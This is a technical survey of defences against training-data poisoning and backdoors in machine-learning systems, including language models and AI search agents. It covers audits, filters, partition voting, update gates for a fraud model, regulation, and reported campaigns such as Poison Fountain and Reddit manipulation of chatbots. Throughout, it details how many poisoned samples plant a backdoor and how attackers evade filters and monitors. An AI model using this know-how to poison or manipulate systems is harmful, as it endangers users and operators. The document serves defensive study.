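Checking for poisoned examples by hand is practical only when the dataset is small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the fine-tuning backdoor needed 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, a reviewer would have to read about 160 examples in the smaller dataset and about 14,000 in the larger one.

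A dataset can contain enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work even if a sample of it is clean. If a team checks a sample of 600 items and finds none poisoned, it can be 95% confident that the poison rate is below 0.5%. In a dataset of 100,000, that still allows nearly 500 poisoned examples, about 25 times as many as the backdoor needs.

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad item they read. If they recognise only one in ten, they have to read ten times as many. The assumption fails for clean-label attacks, because a reviewer who checks only labels will approve all of the poison. Reviewers also can't see examples that an attacker has deleted. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) consider this form of poisoning understudied.

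In active learning, it helps to inspect random samples from the selected batch as well as the pool. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, planted images made up 0.5% of the pool but about 45% of the first batch under entropy selection. Five random images from that batch would include at least one planted image about 95% of the time, though a reviewer would still have to notice the trigger.

### Filtering out unusual examples

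A typical outlier filter trains a model on the suspect data, examines the model's internal representation of each example, and automatically removes the examples furthest from the average of their class. This catches poison whose representation differs from the rest of its class, such as an image of a stop sign with a sticker on it, labeled "speed limit".

Poisoned examples also shift the average more when a class has few examples. Suppose the clean examples of a class have value zero on some feature, and two poisoned ones have value $B$. In a class of 100, the average is $0.02B$, so the poisoned examples are 49 times as far from it as the clean ones. In a class of five, the average is $0.4B$, and the poisoned examples are only 1.5 times as far from it.

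*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published filters on handwritten digits, with nine of the ten classes made rare. A simulated attacker added a trigger to images from the rare classes and relabelled them as the common class. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images that the filter caught, then the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged.

| Size of the common class relative to a rare one | AC | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
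| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 to 1 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 to 1 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

At 100 to 1, SCALE-UP caught all the poisoned data but would also have discarded most of the clean data. At 200 to 1, all three filters were useless. Lin and colleagues explain that such filters rely on class statistics, clusters or a single threshold for all the data. The common class dominates these measures, and the rare classes are too small to measure reliably. A new dataset may well be this uneven, because common cases tend to arrive first.

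The RPP detector examines one image at a time by adding random noise and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Triggers are usually robust to noise, so the prediction for a poisoned image changes less. The detector still needs clean examples to set its threshold. In the standard form of its statistical method, guaranteeing at most 1% false alarms requires at least 99 of them. The model must also have learned the backdoor, so a suspicious batch may pass if the model has not yet learned from it.

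Filters can work very well when they have enough clean examples. SCR, Yang and colleagues' detector, uses 30 clean images per class. It approximates the model's representation of each suspect image with a weighted average of those of clean images from the same class, then subtracts that average. If the remainders for many images in a class point in the same direction, those images may share a trigger. On each of three datasets, SCR caught over 99.5% of poisoned images on average, with false alarms below 2%, against up to twelve attacks.

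Thirty images per class means 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which is far more than many young projects have in total. The poison rates were mostly 1% or 5%, which is 500 or 2,500 images in CIFAR-10. A direction shared by ten poisoned images would probably be much harder to find.

For data that pair images with text, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.4% over 19 poisoned datasets. Three older filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison. Whether a false-alarm rate of 5.4% is acceptable depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If the same rates held for a dataset of 1,000 examples with 17 poisoned, the filter would flag about 17 poisoned examples and 53 clean ones, and someone could check all 70 by hand. With 20 poisoned examples among 100,000, it would flag about 5,400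 clean ones, which someone would have to check or let the filter delete.

Defences performed much worse in other evaluations. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), six defences gave only limited protection to malware detectors, even though the filters among them removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poisoned files were working programs that closely resembled normal ones. No defence in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) detected more than 6% of the poisoned text examples designed for that study. A high detection rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will catch poison designed to look normal.

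Filtering can also remove data that a model needs early in training. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), a language model checked worked solutions for logical inconsistencies and flagged 63.8% of one poisoned set but also 43.9% of a harmless one, because detours and mistakes are common in such data. Solutions that contain them are still useful for training. If ten of 1,000 solutions were poisoned, a filter with these rates would delete about 435 harmless solutions and about six poisoned ones.

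Active learning makes this conflict worse because the acquisition function selects examples that are difficult for the model, while the filter discards examples that don't fit the existing data. If only three of 200 road-sign photographs show snow, a rule that removes the most unusual 5% could delete all three. It would remove ten photographs even if none were poisoned. Sending the flagged examples to a reviewer is safer, and is feasible when the dataset is small.

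Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples that the model learns unusually quickly, so it is less likely to confuse poison with rare cases. However, it works best when there is a lot of poison.

### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record stores who supplied each example, when it arrived and how it reached the dataset. It can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The record doesn't depend on how the example looks, so it can help with clean-label poison that reviewers and filters miss. It can reveal deletions too, because a deleted file's entry remains.

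A record of who supplied each item is most useful after someone finds a bad one. Suppose 100 contributors each supply 100 photographs, and 50 of one contributor's photographs are planted. A reviewer who finds one of them can use the record to check that contributor's other 99. Without the record, finding the other 49 could mean searching all 10,000 photographs again. The record also lets a team remove everything from a bad source and retrain, if the team has kept the data and an earlier version of the model.

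An attacker can get around a record of where each example came from by spreading the poison over many accounts. An honest contributor may also pass on poisoned material from elsewhere, and the record will list a trustworthy source. A fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed since the team received it, but can't show whether it was already poisoned. For a new system, most contributors have no history, so an unfamiliar source is only weak evidence of poisoning. The record is easy to keep from the first example onward but very hard to reconstruct later.

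### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach is to assume that some poisoned data will get through and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part.

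Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, and "stop sign" beats "speed limit" by 38 to 8. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 14 changes, "stop sign" still wins by 24 to 22, but after 15 the vote is tied.

If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives any

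$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and inserts another, possibly into a different part. Even a unanimous vote can't tolerate more than $k/2$ changes.

The guarantee holds for any kind of poisoning, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it applies to one input at a time, and ensures only that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the poisoning. If models trained on clean data would have been wrong, the prediction will still be wrong.

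A larger $k$ raises the maximum number of changes the defense can be guaranteed to withstand, but leaves each model with less data. The table shows this tradeoff in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were guaranteed to still be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
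| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 raised the ceiling from 25 to 125 changes but lowered the number actually tolerated from nine to five. The weaker models' predictions differed more, so the gaps between the top two classes were too small to reach that ceiling. With 1,000 parts, fewer than half of the predictions were correct even without an attack.

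If a team splits 1,000 labelled examples into 50 parts, each model trains on 20 examples. With ten equally common classes, each part will lack about one class on average. Models trained on 20 images of digits each performed well together, but 3,000 of them were voting. For photographs as varied as those in CIFAR-10, even 50 images per model were far too few.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest estimating roughly how many parts a dataset can be split into by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. If a task needs 200 examples, a dataset of 1,000 allows five parts, and even a unanimous vote then tolerates only two changes. A hard task can also limit a large dataset to few parts. On 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model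 to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16.

Training time is less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made each of the 16 models narrower and trained all of them in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model, but predictions became several times slower.

Splitting the data can also weaken an attack too large for the guarantee, because each model sees fewer poisoned examples, even though their share of its data stays the same. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some training images and gave them all the same false label. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against one model but only 23% against a vote of 16 models, each of which saw about two. With 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per model, the vote made almost no difference (98% compared with 97%). This fits the evidence that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than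 on their share of the data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the basic method's guarantee by using each example in more than one model. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation, another variant, trains each model on data from a different period. Its guarantee covers attacks that start late enough or end soon enough, so it suits a growing dataset whose oldest data are trustworthy, provided the arrival times are reliable. These variants still rely on the basic assumption in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that poisoned examples are few compared with the dataset.

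### One vote per user in post-training

A different guarantee covers language models that learn from their users. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes BBoxER, which improves an already trained model by trial and error. Each round, the software proposes a small change to the parameters. In the simplest case, each user votes once for the old or the new version, and the majority decides. Only the result of the vote reaches the learning algorithm, so a user can't push the model in a direction of their choice, which is what the attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* did with ratings.

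Suppose $s$ users vote in each of $b$ rounds, and the attacker controls $m$ votes per round. The attacker can change a result only if the honest vote comes within $m$ of a tie. In the worst case for the defender, honest users are evenly split and vote like fair coins. The chance of any exact count is then at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi s)}$, and there are at most $2m+1$ counts close enough to a tie. Adding up over all rounds, the chance that the attacker changes the final model is at most

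$$b(2m+1)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi s}}.$$

Labiad and colleagues give a bound half this size, which seems to be a mistake. Their formula implies that two fair votes split evenly at most 28% of the time, but the actual chance is 50%. Correcting this doesn't change how the bound grows with the number of users.

With 100 rounds and a million votes per round, one dishonest voter has at most a 24% chance of changing the model, and the bound gives no guarantee against six or more. With 100 million votes per round, the chance falls to at most 2.4%, and the bound gives no guarantee against 63 or more. The number of voters an attacker needs therefore grows with the square root of the number of users, so the share they need shrinks. Partitioning scales better because doubling the data allows twice as many parts of the same size, and the method then tolerates twice as many changes if the votes divide in the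 same proportions.

For a small system with 10,000 votes per round and 100 rounds, the bound exceeds 100% for a single attacker, so it guarantees nothing. An attack could still fail, because the attacker can only tip close votes between versions that the software proposed, and a different model is not necessarily harmful. The paper's experiments measure BBoxER's accuracy and leakage of training data, but not its performance under poisoning.

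BBoxER also improves a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. On school mathematics problems, 300 rounds of BBoxER raised a model's accuracy by about two percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by nearly eight.

### Trusted examples, pretrained models and limits on contributors

A team that can take only one extra precaution should probably choose a small set of trusted data. The team can use it to set the threshold for filters such as RPP, supply reference images for SCR, and test the model on data the attacker hasn't touched. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), many methods for detecting or repairing an already poisoned model also need a trusted set.

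The team has to collect the clean examples itself or get them from a source it controls. If it picks 300 at random from data with a poison rate of 0.5%, the chance that all 300 are clean is 22%. The set should also include rare but legitimate cases, since filters wrongly flag these as poison.

A clean pretrained model also helps by reducing the number of examples that the new task needs. Levine and Feizi's experiments with false labels suggest how much this could matter. They assumed that the attacker could change labels but not images, so every model could safely learn its visual features from all the unlabelled images. With the training data split into 1,000 parts of only 50 labels each, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, up from 44.5%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

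That guarantee doesn't cover planted images, because an attacker could use them to corrupt the shared features. If the features instead came from a model trained elsewhere on clean data, an inserted image would again affect only one vote, and the original guarantee would apply. A young project could then use more parts. The team would have to trust whoever trained the model, and if its parameters were public, they would still help an attacker design poison.

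Limiting how much data each contributor can supply requires no clean data. If a backdoor takes 17 examples and each account may supply two, the attacker needs nine accounts. A limit also slows the gradual shift of a monitor that learns from its users. But the limit can't be very strict when there are few contributors, because with ten of them, at least one has to supply 10% or more of the data.

A team could also combine contributor limits with partitioning by putting everything from one contributor into the same part. The guarantee would then be measured in contributors instead of examples. With ten parts, four dishonest contributors could not change a unanimous prediction, however much each of them submitted. Both methods depend on checking identity, because they fail if one person can open many accounts, much as the simulated attacker in *WAPP* used many internet addresses.

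| Measure | Needs | Stops | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random audit | Reviewers who can recognise poison | Visible poison at a high rate | About $3/p$ items to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
| Outlier filter | Enough examples of each class, often some of them trusted | Poison that looks unusual to the model | Lost rare examples, or time to review the flagged ones |
| Provenance records | Reliable identities and times from the start | Further poison from a source already caught | Storage and record-keeping |
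| Partition and vote | Many times the data that one model needs | Any kind of poison, up to half the vote gap | Lower accuracy and slower predictions |
| One vote per user (BBoxER) | Very many independent users | A few dishonest voters in each round | Slower and smaller improvements |
| Small trusted set | Examples collected independently | Nothing alone, but makes filters and tests more reliable | Labelling, especially with many classes |
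| Clean pretrained model | A trustworthy supplier | Some attacks, by reducing the data that the task needs | A new dependency, and features that an attacker may know |
| Contributor limits | Many contributors and a check on identity | Large amounts of poison from a few accounts | Useful data from the most active honest contributors |

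## Deciding when a system is ready to deploy

Every defence available to a team with little data means giving up accuracy, time or some of that data. A team can also limit the harm from poisoned data by restricting what the system may do. Deployment involves three decisions that teams often treat as one: when people may rely on the system's outputs, when the system may collect data from use, and when those data may change the model.

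Suppose a payments company has a new fraud model. The company must decide when the model may block payments, when to start storing the payments the model scores, and when to train the model on them. Doing one doesn't commit the company to the others. For example, it could let the model block payments but keep it frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed after release.

| Arrangement | Who acts on the output | Data from use | What changes the model |
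| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial without effect | Nobody | Stored | Nothing |
| Advice only, frozen model | A person, who can overrule it | Stored or discarded | Nothing |
| Automatic decisions, frozen model | The system | Stored or discarded | Nothing |
| Reviewed updates | A person or the system | Stored | Batches that the team has checked |
| Automatic updates | A person or the system | Used as they arrive | Anything that users send |

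Freezing the model prevents new poisoned data from affecting it, but does not remove a backdoor planted before release. If the company trains on its stored payment records a year later, the training data will include any poisoned records from the first week.

When a model is used only for advice, a person makes the final decision. This helps only if the person reviews the cases the model gets wrong. A clerk who reviews only the payments that the model flags will catch honest payments flagged by mistake, but will never see a fraudulent payment that a backdoor has let through.

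One problem with collecting new data is that the model's decisions affect which data come back. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model blocks 80 of these along with 40 honest ones. The company learns the outcomes of only the 9,880 payments that went through, of which 20, or 0.2%, were fraudulent. A model retrained on those payments would learn from data in which fraud is five times rarer than it really is, with few examples of the kinds the old model caught.

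This happens even without an attacker. The company can correct for it by investigating blocked payments, or by letting a small random share of them through and accepting the losses. An attacker can make it worse because a payment that nobody disputes counts as honest. Someone who controls both the card and the shop can therefore use correctly processed payments to create falsely labelled examples for only the transaction fees.

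### Whether an immature model is worth attacking

Zhi and colleagues studied attacks on a model that already performed well, partly because they see limited value in attacking one whose predictions are unreliable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, had argued in 2018 that attacks in the early rounds are dangerous too, because people may start using a model before its training has converged if it is accurate enough for their purposes.

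The two groups had different systems in mind. In federated learning, the server sends the unfinished model to participants' devices in every round, so someone can easily use it before training ends. Zhi and colleagues' model goes into service only after it has trained on a full dataset. The important question in both cases is whether anyone acts on the model's outputs, which can happen long before the model is finished.

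An unreliable model is also well worth attacking. If the fraud model catches only 60% of fraudulent payments, a fraudster already gets through 40% of the time, and a backdoor that works 99% of the time adds 59 percentage points. Against a mature model that catches 95%, the same backdoor adds 94 points. The mature model is the more rewarding target, but the immature one may have fewer people watching it.

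Poisoned examples collected early can also affect the mature model. In the federated experiment, honest updates soon overwrote backdoors from the first rounds, but the attacker had taken part only once and left no poisoned data to be reused. A company that stores all its examples and retrains on them trains every new version on the poisoned ones too.

If the model never stops learning, an attacker among the participants only has to wait to be picked. In the word-prediction experiment, the server picked 100 of about 83,000 participants per round, so each had a 0.12% chance. The chance of a particular participant being picked at least once is about 70% over 1,000 rounds and almost 100% over 10,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that only the model's lifetime limits these opportunities.

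### What waiting costs

These arguments favour waiting, but some of the data a system needs may be available only after deployment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of phone keyboards, which learn from private messages because people's typing differs a lot from public text. Zhi and colleagues write that released models often have to adapt to data unlike their original training set, for instance in medical diagnosis.

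The payments company has the same difficulty with rare kinds of fraud. If one kind occurs in one of every 10,000 payments and the model needs 100 examples of it, the company has to see about a million payments, which takes about 500 days at 2,000 payments a day. If the company keeps the system away from real payments until it has those examples, its customers will go on losing money during that time.

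Waiting for a larger dataset also does little against backdoors, since the number of poisoned examples they need hardly grows with the dataset.

A company has the least reason to delay collecting data and the most reason to delay letting that data change the model. Stored payment records can't affect the model until someone trains on them, and the company can still delete a suspicious batch. If the model trains on a bad batch, that batch will have influenced decisions by the time anyone notices. Collecting early does mean keeping information about customers and giving an attacker longer to plant examples. But a company that records where each payment came from can start collecting long before it knows how it will use the data.

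### What an acceptance test can show

Before people rely on a system, the team usually tests it on cases with known answers. If it passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, the team can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is at most about $3/300$, or 1%, by the same calculation used for a random audit that finds no poison. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

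The calculation requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. Three hundred payments from ten shops provide less information than 300 from different shops, because the model may fail on all of one shop's payments for the same reason. The overall failure rate can also be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If a certain kind of customer makes 0.2% of payments, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

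Repeated testing weakens the result further. If a company tests a new version every week on 300 fresh cases, and each version has a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing. Over ten weeks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

None of this helps with a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned its main task, "but not what *else* it has learned". The 1% limit applies to ordinary payments, which hardly ever contain the trigger. The attacker's payments all contain it, so the model may fail on every one of them while its measured failure rate stays at zero.

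More tests of the same kind wouldn't change this, unless the team happened to guess the trigger. An acceptance test is therefore reasonable evidence that honest customers can rely on a model, but much weaker evidence that an update from unknown contributors is safe.

### An update gate for a fraud model

Suppose the payments company has released its model and now wants to train on the data it has collected. An update gate is a series of checks that the new data, and then the new model, must pass. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested this exact combination of checks.

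1. The company puts new payments in quarantine for 60 days, separate from the training data, and records the account, the time and the source of the label. Customers may take weeks to dispute a charge, so an undisputed payment means little at first. If investigators catch a fraudulent account during those 60 days, they can delete its other payments before the model has learned from any of them.

2. It accepts at most five payments from any one account. The cap has to apply to the total over all updates, because otherwise a single account could supply 50 planted payments in ten weekly batches of five.

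3. It trains a candidate model and tries it on a fixed, trusted test set of 500 fraudulent and 500 honest payments. Investigators have confirmed every label, and the company never trains on these payments.

4. It runs the candidate alongside the current model for two weeks, without letting the candidate block or approve anything. At 2,000 payments a day, the models score 28,000 payments. If they disagree on 1% of these, staff have 280 to read, and should start with those that only the candidate would approve.

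5. It lets the candidate decide for 5% of accounts for another two weeks, with a limit on the size of each payment.

6. It keeps the old model, and a list of the examples behind every version, so that it can go back.

Each step has a weakness that an attacker could use. In the third, the company can miss a slow decline if it compares the candidate only with the version just before it. Suppose the current model misses 50 of the 500 frauds, and the company tolerates up to five more misses to allow for chance. After ten updates, the model could be missing 100 without ever failing the test. Attackers use this kind of gradual displacement against systems that learn continuously, and the company can limit it by also comparing every candidate with the first released version. The fixed test set also becomes outdated, so the company needs a second, more recent one for new kinds of fraud.

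The two-week trial may reveal signs of manipulation that the test set can't. If 30 of the payments that only the candidate would approve come from six accounts opened in the same week, the company has a good reason to stop. But an attacker who sends no triggered payments during the trial will leave no such pattern.

During the limited release, the company should assign whole accounts to the candidate. If it assigned 5% of individual payments at random, a fraudster who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of reaching the candidate at least once. When whole accounts are assigned, trying again doesn't help unless the fraudster opens new accounts.

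Rollback can also fail if the poisoned payments are still in the training data. Restoring the old parameters removes the backdoor from the live system, but the next update will put it back. The company has to remove those payments and retrain from a version of the model that predates the first of them.

The cap is the step most likely to harm honest users, since it discards data from the busiest accounts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this kind of harm in federated learning, where they limited the size of each participant's update and added random noise. Their attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of 1,000 participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Replacing the average of the updates with their median, another way to limit the influence of unusual participants, lowered word-prediction accuracy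 from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

The whole gate takes nearly three months, so the model learns about every new kind of fraud that much later. Staff could write a temporary rule by hand for an urgent case. Letting urgent data skip the quarantine would be riskier, because an attacker could try to make planted examples look urgent.

### What the law and official guidance require

The main binding text is the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the providers of high-risk systems. Those duties would probably not apply to the company in the example, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

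The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the data rules, as amended in July 2026, for systems that the Act covers. Providers must have suitable practices for the origin, collection, labelling, cleaning and updating of their data. They must look for gaps and for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

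Article 10 sets no minimum amount of data. The provider has to assess the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the datasets it needs, so a seed set of 200 might be acceptable for one purpose and far too small for another.

Article 15, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs shape their future inputs. The article doesn't prohibit automatic updates or set a standard for how much testing is enough.

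The two articles can pull in different directions, because filtering out unusual examples to remove poison can leave the data less representative.

Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. The dates were postponed by an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Providers will still need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for that plan, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

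The main American documents are advisory, and none prescribes a number of training examples. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published guidance on AI data security, which recommends tracking where data come from and using cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has altered them. NIST's 2025 report, AI 100-2, classifies attacks and defences and gives standard terms for them.

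The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans applies most directly to updates. The maker of a medical device can ask the agency to authorise changes to a model in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that wants to go beyond its authorised plan generally needs a new review. This is similar to the update gate, with the rules set before the new data arrive.

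### How likely an attack is

How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how often people try to poison models and how often they succeed. There is plenty of recent evidence of attempts, but most of the successful ones involve something other than training.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data, which is code with logic errors and other bugs, where the programs that collect training text will find them. A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore adds that nobody knows how many sites will take part, or whether developers can easily filter the material out.

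The project has not demonstrated an effect on any model. Its approach also looks inefficient, because faulty code without a trigger does only general damage. Making a large model worse at programming would probably take far more documents than the few hundred that can plant a backdoor.

Other campaigns have changed what AI systems tell people. According to *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI had gained 34,000 users by August. In June, DuckDuckGo's search assistant stated as fact that President Trump had died, a story the forum had invented. It cited Reddit posts and a fake local news site. The security specialist Teddy Ferdinand pointed out that the model may have been working correctly, since the pages it retrieved and summarised were false.

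The same explanation probably applies to a case in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, in which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, that is very fast for a new page to get into a model's training data, but about what one would expect from a chatbot that searches the web.

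Companies have a commercial reason to manipulate the data that chatbots draw on. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, a group of compounds that includes some weight-loss drugs, were spamming a forum on self-experimentation. *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* (Jacobs) describes accounts with long, ordinary-looking histories that start popular discussions and then work in brand names. The forum's moderators banned new standalone posts on peptides and hormone therapy, and worry about punishing honest users by mistake. Their account is good evidence of an organised attempt, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot recommended a product as a result.

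A Cornell Tech study measured this in a simulation. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) reports that the researchers added false text to pages after an AI research agent had retrieved them, to avoid misleading real users. About 13 words were enough to get an invented product into 38% to 51% of answers, and spreading the message over several sources raised this to as much as 62%. These rates apply only when the agent retrieves the altered page. If it did so for half of all relevant questions, the overall rates would be half as high. User-generated sites, which anyone can edit, supplied between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses the agents retrieved.

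Freezing a model does not protect a system from manipulated text that it looks up while answering, so a team has to control what the system retrieves as well as what it learns from. Manipulated text is easier to deal with afterwards if it was only retrieved, because removing the page from the search results removes its influence, while a poisoned model needs retraining.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". But none of the memorandum's four main cases establishes that data poisoned by an outsider changed the parameters of a model in public use and caused harm. The public record doesn't show that users retrained the chatbot Tay, the first case. The second, on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, demonstrates a route into training data. The third is the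 Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation whose articles, in Hershkovitz's words, "may" end up in training data. The fourth is a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. Systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may also be more likely to be compromised than the well-known chatbots. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the chatbots' developers filter and review data heavily, while these other systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article gives no example of an attack on such a system, but a bank that found a backdoor in its fraud model would have little reason to announce it.
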